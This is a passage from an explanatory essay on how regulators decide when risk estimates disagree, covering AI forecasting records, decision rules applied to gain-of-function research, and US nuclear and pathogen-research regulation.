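Later forecasts had the same bias. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts held up well if readers took "six months" to mean six to 18. Todd reports that he had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters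 expected, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is among the most accurate forecasts Todd examined, but it overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

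These results justify giving experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, but it is harder to say how much more because the forecasts share a common cause of error. Todd attributes much of his own error to doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and anyone who guessed wrong about that would miss on many benchmarks at once. The probabilities each group gave to the tournament's four AI results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but by closer to 3 to 1 if all four reflect one surprise.

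A forecaster's accuracy about AI capabilities is only indirect evidence of their accuracy about catastrophe. A forecaster may expect rapid progress but also expect companies to control the results, or may underestimate AI and still be right that extinction is difficult to cause. Hadshar reports a survey, taken after the tournament, that gives a rough idea of how much expectations about progress matter. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. When told to assume human-level AI by 2070, they gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who accepted that AI would arrive early would therefore still give a much lower figure than the experts.

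However, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people, and 3% for the whole group. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them already knew each other's views. The measure may therefore reflect familiarity with a small community more than insight into AI.

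Changing the weights makes only a modest difference to the tournament's pooled estimate. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% is 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises it to 2.3%, ignoring the superforecasters raises it to 3%, and giving the experts a 10% weight lowers it to 0.6%. These figures assume that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, and Karger sees no guarantee of that. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real.

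## Deciding when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold

An official who has checked, corrected and weighted the estimates may still have one below the threshold for permitting the research and another above it. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but it works best when analysts can estimate the probabilities of harm with reasonable confidence. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. Several rival rules can give opposite answers from the same figures. Before choosing among them, the official should check whether the disagreement affects the decision.

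### Whether the disagreement matters

Take an invented proposal. Assessors expect the research to save 1,000 lives per laboratory-year, and a pandemic that started in the laboratory would kill 20 million people. The break-even probability is

1,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1 in 20,000 per laboratory-year.

Critics put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000, and supporters put it so low that the expected deaths are negligible, as Fouchier did for his laboratory. The break-even probability lies between these estimates, so the expected result of approval depends on which is right.

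| Decision | If the high estimate is right | If the low estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 19,000 more deaths | 1,000 fewer deaths |
| Refuse | No change | No change |

If the research saved 30,000 lives per laboratory-year, break-even would be about 1 in 670. Approval would then have the better expected result under both estimates, so the official wouldn't need to settle the disagreement. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* formalizes this test, calling a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability the decision-maker considers possible. Neither approval nor refusal passes in the original invented case, where the estimates fall on both sides of break-even.

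Disputes about benefits can matter as much as disputes about risk. The earlier recalculation of Fouchier's chain gave a pandemic risk between 1 in 1.5 million and 1 in 150,000 per laboratory-year, both below the break-even risk of 1 in 20,000 for research that saves 1,000 lives. If the research saved only 100 lives, the break-even risk would be 1 in 200,000, which lies between the two estimates.

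The same test works for an AI model. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI help without safeguards would add about 12,000 expected deaths per year from bioterrorism. A model that saved 50,000 lives a year through medical research would easily pass at that figure but fail at the top of his range, 305,000 deaths.

### How much weight the high estimate needs

If the official gives the high estimate a weight w, the expected number of lives saved by approval is

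1,000 − (20,000 × w).

This is zero when w is 5%. At a weight of 10%, approval would lead to an average net loss of 1,000 lives per laboratory-year, so the official should refuse, despite being 90% confident that the research is safe. Two officials can therefore agree to refuse even if one gives the estimate a weight of 10% and the other 60%.

The formula uses the arithmetic mean, which suits estimates that rest on incompatible assumptions. With equal weights and Fouchier's figure as the low estimate, the arithmetic mean leads to refusal, whereas the geometric mean would lead to approval.

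Refusal can also be temporary. Suppose a study could establish for certain which estimate is right. If the higher risk estimate has a 10% weight, there is a 90% chance that the result would allow the research to proceed, saving 1,000 lives per laboratory-year. Without the study, the official refuses and saves nobody, so the study's value of information is up to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 lives per laboratory-year, before subtracting its cost.

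At a weight of 2%, the official would approve the research without the study, so the study would help only by stopping the research if it turned out to be dangerous. The study would be worth 0.02 × 19,000 = 380 lives. Its value peaks at 950 lives when the weight is 5%, where the official has no reason to prefer either decision.

Real studies have errors, which reduce their value. Suppose a study classifies 10% of safe laboratories as dangerous and 10% of dangerous ones as safe. If the high estimate starts with a 10% weight, the study is worth 620 lives, compared with 900 for one without errors. If it instead misses half of the dangerous laboratories, it is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result leaves the high estimate with a weight of 5.8% and the official still refuses. Counting pandemics at a handful of laboratories is also useless, because seventy laboratory-years without one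 would lower the weight only from 10% to 9.4%.

### What the rival rules choose

The table applies seven rules to the proposal at three weights. For maxmin expected utility, it assumes that the official considers every weight from half to twice the stated one.

| Rule | What the official needs to know | 2% weight | 4% weight | 10% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Benefits, harms and one pooled probability | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
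| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | The result of each option on each estimate | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 95% upper bound | A probability that the risk is 95% likely not to exceed | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Maxmin expected utility | A range of plausible weights | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Robust decision making | Results across many simulated futures | Depends on the futures | Depends on the futures | Depends on the futures |
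| Precautionary principle, strong form | Whether serious harm is possible | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The weak form of the precautionary principle is missing because it doesn't select an option.

### Expected value and its critics

During the US funding pause, the National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis of gain-of-function research from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, applied several decision rules to an invented H5N1 case. Without the research, a natural pandemic has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, so expected deaths are 10 million. The research has a 50% chance of producing control measures that would cut the natural toll to 40 million, but it adds a 1.1% chance of a pandemic through accident or misuse, including a 0.06% chance of one that kills 2.5 billion. Expected deaths with the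 research are 9.66 million, so the rule of minimising expected deaths favours going ahead.

Selgelid doubts that expected value is cautious enough when one of the outcomes is ruinous. He gives the example of a bet on one roll of a die, in which the player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The average gain is 83 cents, but almost nobody without a fortune would accept a one in six chance of losing their house for it.

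A defender can reply that the bet shows only that money is a poor measure of value, since losing a house is far more than 100,000 times as bad as losing a dollar. Someone who thinks that 20 million deaths in one pandemic are ten times as bad as 20 million separate deaths can multiply the harm by ten. Break-even then falls to 1 in 200,000, and a weight of only 0.5% on the high estimate is enough to justify refusal. This makes the official's caution explicit, although no evidence can establish that ten is the right multiplier.

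Selgelid's other, practical objection is that the rule requires a probability for every important outcome, which he considers unrealistic for this research. Precision matters in his own example, where raising all the laboratory probabilities by 13% would reverse the conclusion. The official needs much less precision for the 1,000-life proposal, because both estimates are far from break-even and only the weight is left to judge.

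### Worst cases and regrets

Under maximin, the official picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If approval could end in a pandemic and refusal could not, the official refuses. The rule uses no probabilities, which is attractive when assessors disagree about them by a factor of millions.

But the official would also have to refuse if everyone agreed that the chance was one in a trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, says maximin is generally "a terrible idea" for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) allows exceptions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. In that situation, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well support the same precautions.

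Maximin is easier to defend when nobody can assign probabilities at all, which is why Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear*, finds it appealing for potential climate catastrophes. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns that even then it causes serious problems if eliminating the worst case imposes high costs, creates new uncertain risks or gives up possible "miracles". For flu research, a miracle might be a vaccine against all strains. An official considering the 1,000-life proposal has some evidence about the probabilities and would give up a substantial benefit by refusing, so maximin is hard to justify there.

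The choice under maximin also depends on which outcomes the official lists. In Selgelid's example, maximin leads to refusal because a laboratory pandemic could kill 2.5 billion people and a natural one only 100 million. If a natural pandemic could also kill 2.5 billion, the worst outcomes would be equally bad and maximin would no longer favour refusal. Selgelid also considers the opposite rule, maximax, under which the official picks the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax would favour any project with some chance of a miracle, but he notes that people who buy lottery tickets or fund speculative science follow something like it.

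Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have been, and the official picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. Approving the proposal causes a regret of 19,000 lives if the high estimate is right, and refusing it causes a regret of 1,000 if the low one is right, so the official refuses. If the research saved 15,000 lives, the regrets would be 5,000 for approval and 15,000 for refusal, and the official would approve.

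With two options and two estimates, the rule always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% weight on each estimate, although it seems to avoid weights. Its ranking of two options can also change when someone proposes a third. Suppose the official could fund no laboratories, one or thirty.

| Option | Regret if the high estimate is right | Regret if the low estimate is right | Maximum regret |
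|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| One laboratory | 19,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Thirty laboratories | 570,000 | 0 | 570,000 |

The official now funds one laboratory, although adding the thirty-laboratory plan, by far the worst option, changed nothing about the risks or benefits of a single laboratory. A supporter of the rule can answer that regret is meant to be comparative, and that a larger missed opportunity is a reason to take more risk. That describes regret fairly, but the rule still lets anyone who can add proposals to the agenda influence the result. An official who uses it should at least settle the list of realistic options first.

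### Upper bounds and sets of probabilities

Many regulators prefer a cautious estimate to an average one. The official might approve the research only if the risk is at least 95% likely to be below break-even. If the high estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a 10% weight, the risk is only 90% likely to be below break-even, and the official refuses. If the high estimate has a 4% weight, that probability rises to 96%, and the official approves.

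In this example, a 95% bound happens to change the decision at the same 5% weight as expected value does, but it does not adjust to the size of the harm. If a pandemic would kill 200 million people, a 4% weight on the high estimate means 8,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, eight times the benefit, yet the official would still approve the research because the bound excludes that estimate. The rule can also be too strict. If the research saved 15,000 lives and a pandemic killed 20 million people, an official who gave the high estimate a 10% weight would refuse a project that saves a net 13,000 lives on average.

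A regulator can require more confidence where an accident would be worse, such as 99.9% for pandemics. This helps, but choosing the right level of confidence for each harm requires the expected value calculation that the bound was supposed to replace.

Maxmin expected utility is a compromise between expected value and maximin. It grew out of an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a drawn ball usually don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this, because if they thought it was less than 50%, they should be eager to bet on red from that urn.

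Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference by supposing that people consider a set C of possible probabilities for the second urn. They value each option at

the minimum, over every P in C, of its expected utility under P.

If the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour has an expected payoff of at least $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must behave as if they followed this rule. One condition, a taste for hedging, is that if a person finds two bets equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, splitting the stake between black and red in the second urn guarantees $50.

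Suppose the official deciding on the research proposal considers weights from 1% to 4% plausible. Approval then saves at least 200 lives on average, so the official approves. If the plausible weights run from 2% to 8%, approval could lead to a net loss of 600 lives on average, so the official refuses. Unlike maximin, the rule permits research that could cause a catastrophe, as long as the catastrophe is unlikely enough under every plausible weight.

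Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not determine which probabilities belong in the set, and whether the research goes ahead depends on the most pessimistic one. A single alarmist assessor could therefore block any project. To prevent this, an official can exclude any estimate that contains an arithmetic error or treats dependent safeguards as independent, and can require a reason for every weight at the edge of the range. The rule is then a useful check on expected value. At 2% and 10%, both methods give the same answer, and the official can decide. At 4% they give different answers, and a study that settled the matter would be worth up to 760 lives per laboratory-year, so the official has a strong reason to commission one.

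### Testing a decision against many futures

Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts simulate how each option performs in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They use these failures to design better options, and test those too. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. An early application compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The tax and subsidies together performed well across a wide range of futures, even though people disagreed about how easily new technology would spread.

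One common criterion is to choose the option that does acceptably well in the largest share of futures. That share depends on how the analysts choose the futures. Suppose they simulate pandemic risks between Fouchier's 3 in 100 billion and 1 in 1,000. Approving the invented proposal beats refusing it in 83% of futures if they space the risks evenly on a logarithmic scale, but in only 5% if they space them evenly on an ordinary scale. Their spacing has much the same effect as a choice of weights, even though they have assigned no probabilities.

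Practitioners can reply that they use the simulations mainly to understand the options and rarely decide by counting futures. For the flu research, the simulations would show that approval fails only when the risk is above 1 in 20,000, and the analysts could then look for a design that keeps the risk below that level. They could also propose starting with one laboratory and stopping if its staff miss an exposure. Helping analysts find new options is the method's main advantage over the other rules, which only rank the options they are given. The method works best when a warning arrives before the harm is irreversible, but an undetected infection may give none.

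### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions. A weak one appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this version, the official must take the high estimate seriously even though nobody has proved it, but can still either approve or refuse the proposal.

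*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* reports the usual complaint that weak versions of the principle are trivial, since nobody thinks precautions require certainty. But weak versions at least rule out the argument that a regulator can ignore a danger until someone has proved it, which a laboratory that has never had an accident may well be tempted to make.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might cause serious harm of unknown likelihood, so here they require refusal. Selgelid reports Sunstein's objection that refusal may also cause serious harm. If the research could help control a natural pandemic, the principle forbids both conducting the research and refusing it. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that the principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely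 enough to use as a decision rule.

To avoid the contradiction, Sunstein applies the principle only to catastrophes that are likely enough to take seriously. The official must then say how many deaths make a catastrophe and how likely one must be for the principle to apply. Selgelid points out that both options may still exceed these limits, since a natural flu pandemic is deadly and fairly likely.

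A better answer is to count only the danger that the decision adds or removes. Refusing the proposal gives up only the benefit of 1,000 lives per laboratory-year, the same as a reduction of 1 in 20,000 in the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills 20 million. The official can compare that with the risk the laboratory adds. This makes the principle coherent, but it also brings back the break-even calculation. The only remaining difference is the decision to be more careful about one kind of error than the other, which is a question about the burden of proof.

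### Benefits that other research could provide

All of these calculations assume a benefit of 1,000 lives, but critics of gain-of-function research dispute its benefits as strongly as its safety. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) leaves open whether the hoped-for benefits will ever arrive.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) examines the two main benefits that supporters of these experiments claim. The first is better surveillance, because health authorities could watch wild viruses for dangerous mutations. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported over 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, but a major public database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds. Most of these were more than eight months old when they appeared. A mutation's effect also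 depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of dangerous mutations from one strain can mislead people about another. Most live bird markets in China stayed open despite much stronger warning signs from H7N9 bird flu than such a list could provide.

The second claimed benefit is faster vaccine development. Lipsitch and Galvani reply that laboratories can explore only a few of the ways a virus might adapt, and that nobody can know whether the next pandemic strain will resemble any of them. They think vaccines that each protect against many strains are a better investment.

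Supporters have a good answer to part of this criticism. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argue that if ferrets are a poor guide to human transmission, the experiments are less risky as well as less beneficial. If the results apply to people only half the time, the expected benefit and the expected harm may both halve, leaving the balance between them the same. But this answer doesn't address slow surveillance or closed-minded vaccine planners, which reduce the benefit without reducing the risk.

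A benefit counts in favor of dangerous research only to the extent that safer work could not provide it. Suppose the same money, spent on computer models and experiments with isolated viral proteins, would save 600 lives per laboratory-year without any pandemic risk. The dangerous research then adds only 400. Its break-even probability falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000, and a 2% weight on the high estimate is enough to reject it. If the safer work would save more than 1,000 lives per laboratory-year, the money should go to it even if the dangerous research carries no risk.

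The answer can depend on how a funder defines an alternative. In 2013 the US health department required that there be "no feasible alternative methods to address the same scientific question" at lower risk. A virologist asking whether H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals easily passes this test, because Casadevall and his colleagues consider the ferret experiments the only way to demonstrate it with certainty. A vaccine project answers a different question, so it would not count as an alternative even if it saved more lives. Lipsitch and Galvani would compare public health benefits instead. Evans (2018) similarly criticizes a later US framework in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, arguing that different experiments can promote the same values. Comparing health benefits is more sensible for a public funder, which pays for this research to protect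 health.

### Benefits that nobody can forecast

Casadevall and his colleagues also argue that basic knowledge proves useful in ways nobody can foresee, so a list of known uses underestimates its value. Gryphon's team had too little data to quantify the benefits, so it described them in words. An official who sets the benefit at zero because there is no figure would be treating missing data as evidence of no benefit.

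Calculating how large the benefit would have to be, instead of estimating it, can help the official decide. To break even, the research must save 10,000 lives per laboratory-year if the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 2,000, but only 13 if it is 1 in 1.5 million. Supporters can then say whether such a benefit is plausible and how it might come about.

Studies of vaccines or harmless viruses can also have unforeseen benefits, so the possibility of such benefits favours gain-of-function research only if there is some reason to expect more of them from it. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report that a workshop found the disputed research to be a very small fraction of biology. They offer this partly as reassurance, but it also suggests that refusing the riskiest projects would leave most opportunities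 for discovery open.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) concluded in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the pandemic supported some arguments on each side of the debate over gain-of-function research and cast doubt on others. COVID-19 showed how much harm a new virus can do, which strengthens both the case for research that might prevent a natural pandemic and the case against research that might cause one.

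### Who bears the risk

A total of lives saved and lost doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 25,000 per laboratory-year, which makes 800 expected deaths, and the research saves 1,000 lives, so the proposal passes the break-even test. If all the benefits go to one billion people in rich countries, while the deaths are spread evenly over eight billion, the rich countries gain a net 900 lives and everyone else loses 700.

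Ordinary research ethics mainly concerns people who take part in experiments, so it gives little protection to others whom the research endangers. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that its principles should also cover research that endangers the public. They rely on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code requires an experiment to produce results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods", and its risk to be in proportion to the humanitarian benefit.

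The code also requires each participant's consent, which billions of people can't give individually. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be impossible to follow, since it would forbid driving down a street. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed. Drivers and pedestrians endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads.

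Hansson's principle rules out the proposal that benefits only rich countries, whatever its total. A supporter could object that the relevant system is science as a whole, which has brought vaccines to poor countries too. But then the benefits of safer projects could be used to justify any dangerous one. Selgelid objects instead that some inequality is unavoidable, and that an absolute principle would block research with enormous benefits if even a few people gained nothing. He suggests that imposing a risk is more acceptable the more fairly the system treats those exposed. On this view, a funder could improve an unfair proposal, for example by guaranteeing poorer countries access to any resulting vaccine.

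Selgelid applies the same idea of degrees to the whole decision. He lists eight considerations:

- the importance of the research question
- whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks
- how far the researchers have minimised the risks
- whether anyone could manage the remaining risks
- justice
- democratic governance
- the quality of the evidence
- acceptance by other countries

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson treat their principles as requirements, whereas Selgelid places each study on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. His approach avoids rejecting an excellent proposal over one minor weakness, but it gives funders no cutoff. He accepts this because he thinks reasonable people will continue to disagree about how much risk to take. He argues that in a democracy the choice should reflect the public's attitude to risk. Scientists can supply the probabilities, but their expertise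 does not entitle them to choose for everyone else between maximizing expected value and following a more cautious rule.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the only evidence is 70 laboratory-years without a pandemic. One regulator approves research only if the applicant shows with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with a risk of up to about 4%, so this regulator refuses. Another regulator stops research only if someone shows that the risk is above 1 in 20,000. The record doesn't show that, so this regulator approves. The two regulators have the same evidence and the same limit, and differ only in what they do when the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above or below it.

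Each standard has a serious weakness. An applicant who relied on the record alone would need 60,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to show that the research is safe enough. A record of 10,000 laboratory-years would not be enough, even though it would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring if the high estimate were right. The regulator could keep refusing after the evidence had almost ruled out the critics' estimate. Under the opposite standard, the most direct proof of danger would be a pandemic, which would come too late to help.

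The costs of the two possible mistakes can show how much proof to require. In the invented proposal, wrongly approving the research costs 19,000 lives per laboratory-year and wrongly refusing it costs 1,000. Approval has the better expected result only if the official is more than

19,000 ÷ (19,000 + 1,000) = 95%

confident that the low estimate is right. The burden of proof therefore falls heavily on the applicant. If a pandemic would kill two million people instead of 20 million, the two mistakes would cost 1,000 lives each, and the required confidence would be 50%. Neither side would then carry a special burden. An official who derives the standard this way can explain why flu research needs stronger evidence of safety than a study of soil bacteria, without demanding proof that the risk is zero.

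It makes sense to require the applicant to disclose the laboratory's equipment, training and past mistakes, because the applicant usually knows most about them. But a laboratory that wants approval has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, so an outside assessor should check its figures. Claims about benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as claims about danger. Otherwise a regulator will either approve research too easily on unsupported hopes of a vaccine or reject almost all of it because of unsupported stories about accidents.

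The standard should also depend on what the government proposes to do. Selgelid notes that censoring a finished study needs stronger grounds than declining to fund research because, unlike a funding refusal, it interferes directly with scientists' freedom. A funder can turn down risky research simply because the money would do more good elsewhere.

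## How nuclear and pathogen-research regulators have decided

In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. About 70 power reactors were then operating in the United States, and none had an accepted risk estimate. The NRC let them keep running and told its staff to continue using the parts of the study that had adequate data. From 2014, the US agencies that fund research on dangerous pathogens faced a similar dispute and also had to decide before it was settled.

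### Reactor rules that did not need a total

The NRC could do without a total because it had not used one to license reactors. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), a history by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, describes the older "deterministic" method. Engineers take a fixed list of accidents that the plant must survive and calculate the consequences of each under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They then compare the results with limits on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, the pressure inside the containment building and the radiation dose to a person at the site boundary. The method accounts for likelihood only roughly, by setting stricter limits for accidents that engineers expect more often.

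The NRC combined these safety margins with layers of protection, a principle it calls defence in depth. A plant must prevent accidents, limit their effects, contain the radioactive material, stand on a suitable site and have an emergency plan. The fuel pellet, its metal tube, the coolant piping and the containment building form four physical barriers that hold the material in. The plant is not supposed to depend on any single layer, so it keeps some protection even if engineers have misjudged one.

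The method's fixed list can miss combinations of small failures like the one that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Fault trees and event trees can cover such combinations. The accident increased the NRC's interest in these techniques, even though the NRC had just disowned the best-known figures produced with them.

### The 1986 safety goals

In August 1986, after a trial period that began in 1983, the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. It derived them from the risks that Americans already faced, so they did not depend on whether the Reactor Safety Study was right. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should increase a neighbour's risks of dying in an accident and of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1% each. Because deaths are hard to calculate directly, later guidance added simpler limits for the reactor itself.

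| Event | Guideline per year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile of the plant | 5 in 10 million | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| Cancer death of an average person within ten miles | 2 in a million | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes |
| Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Later guidance |
| Large, early release of radioactive material from one reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Later guidance |

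The limits are consistent with each other only under an assumption about the consequences of a release. A reactor that had a large early release once in 100,000 years would meet the goal for prompt deaths as long as each release gave an average neighbour no more than a 5% chance of dying, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

A plant does not lose its licence for missing one of these goals. The goals also measure harm narrowly. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure at Fukushima, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Such an accident would count against the limit on core damage but hardly at all against the goal for prompt deaths. Even so, the goals made the reactor dispute more specific, because anyone who thought a plant too dangerous could say which limit it exceeded and by how much.

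### Risk figures beside margins and layers

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely, provided that the methods and data were good enough and that PRA complemented the deterministic method and supported defence in depth. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, PRA was attractive because it covers accidents outside the fixed list and ranks them. Such a ranking can be useful even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. At the Surry plant in Virginia, for example, PRA showed that the largest contributors to core damage in an earthquake were loss of outside electricity and leaking seals, so the operators knew what equipment to examine first.

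The NRC's 1998 guidance for operators who want to modify a plant requires that the modification satisfy existing regulations (or come with a request to change them), preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins, increase risk only slightly, and be monitored afterwards. The NRC regards an increase of less than one core-damage event per million reactor-years as very small. It considers an increase of one to ten per million only if the plant's total is below 100 per million, and it normally rejects increases above ten.

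The operator of the invented plant with two diesel generators, which had about 10 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, might want to service one generator while the reactor runs. If the operator calculates that this would add 0.5 per million, the increase counts as very small. But if every figure in the calculation were ten times too low, the true increase would be 5 per million and the total about 105, just over the limit for an increase of that size. A tenfold error could therefore reverse the decision, which is one reason the NRC also requires the change to pass the tests for margins and layers. Neither the limits nor these tests would help much if assessors disagreed by a factor of a million.

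### What changed after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC first strengthened the layers of protection at US plants. In March 2012 it ordered plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel if a disaster disabled the permanent systems. It also required better water-level gauges in spent fuel pools and reliable vents at reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. The orders did not have to pass the NRC's usual cost-benefit test, so calculated accident rates played little part in them. Separately, the NRC told operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods.

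Risk figures mattered more in a later decision about those vents. In November 2012 NRC staff recommended adding filters to trap radioactive particles. The estimated benefits did not justify the cost, largely because severe accidents appeared so rare, but the staff wanted the filters as an extra layer of defence. The commissioners asked for more analysis in 2013 and abandoned the plan in 2015. The estimated benefit is proportional to the accident rate, and worldwide counts of past accidents give a rate four to ten times the average in recent US assessments. Using that rate would have made the filters look four to ten times as valuable.

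In 2019 the NRC made the portable emergency equipment a permanent requirement. The commissioners voted three to two to remove a draft provision that the equipment must withstand the newly calculated floods and earthquakes, and left those hazards to plant-by-plant review. The NRC had improved its estimates of outside events, the main omission at Fukushima, but did not require every plant's emergency equipment to withstand them.

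### The 2014 pause and the advisory board

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more virulent. The immediate cause was a series of mistakes at government laboratories that summer, although Klotz and Sylvester had already published risk estimates. Officials soon allowed a few influenza and MERS studies to resume, about three months before Gryphon Scientific won the $1.1 million contract to analyse the risks and benefits (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). Officials therefore did not base either the pause or the first exemptions on a formal risk estimate.

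Gryphon released its draft in December 2015. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, planned to discuss it at a meeting in early January and to consider its own draft funding recommendations on the second day. In its final recommendations, issued in May 2016, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It wanted such work to get additional review before being funded, and thought some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risk. It did not name a probability of a pandemic above which funders should reject a project.

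### A ranking, a Bible or a fig leaf

Baruch Fischhoff, who served on a panel advising the board, had doubted from the start that a formal analysis was possible, partly because the data did not exist. He told Undark that Gryphon's team had done a "conscientious job", but that its report was so long and complex that it was "essentially unauditable". It looked authoritative but gave readers little idea of what to do with the numbers.

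Rocco Casagrande, who led the analysis, largely agrees that the report was too long. He told Undark that the team's wish to show all its work "undermined us", and he now wonders whether two pages on specific risks and benefits would have been more useful. He compared the report to the Bible, in which people on any side can find support. But he defends its comparisons between experiments, which identified changes to coronavirus transmissibility, for example, as potentially risky.

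Those comparisons are the best argument for doing the analysis. A funder choosing which proposals deserve extra review needs to know which experiments add the most danger, and it can learn that without knowing the absolute chance of an escape. The board's decision to single out a small subset is consistent with this use, though the analysis may not have caused it. NRC staff use PRA similarly, to rank a plant's weaknesses.

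Outsiders could not audit Gryphon's report partly because Gryphon wrote it for a single policy decision, and the people who had to act on it had a few months to absorb it. The documentation for the Leibstadt reactor in Switzerland is about ten times as long, but specialists use and revise a reactor assessment over the life of the plant, and each incident gives them a chance to find mistakes.

Funding resumed in 2017 under a review process "not all that different from the starting point", and Rozell told Undark that the analysis might have been a "fig leaf" for a decision officials had already made. The sequence of events fits his suspicion, but it would fit equally well if officials had read the analysis and concluded that most of the experiments added little risk. If the board had stated in 2015 what finding would make it recommend a ban, outsiders could have told the two explanations apart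 by checking whether Gryphon's results came close. Because it hadn't, almost any figure in the report was compatible with lifting the pause.

### The 2017 framework in practice

The framework that ended the pause required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review proposals for research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. HHS reviewers considered a risk-benefit analysis of each project but had no numerical limit to compare it with.

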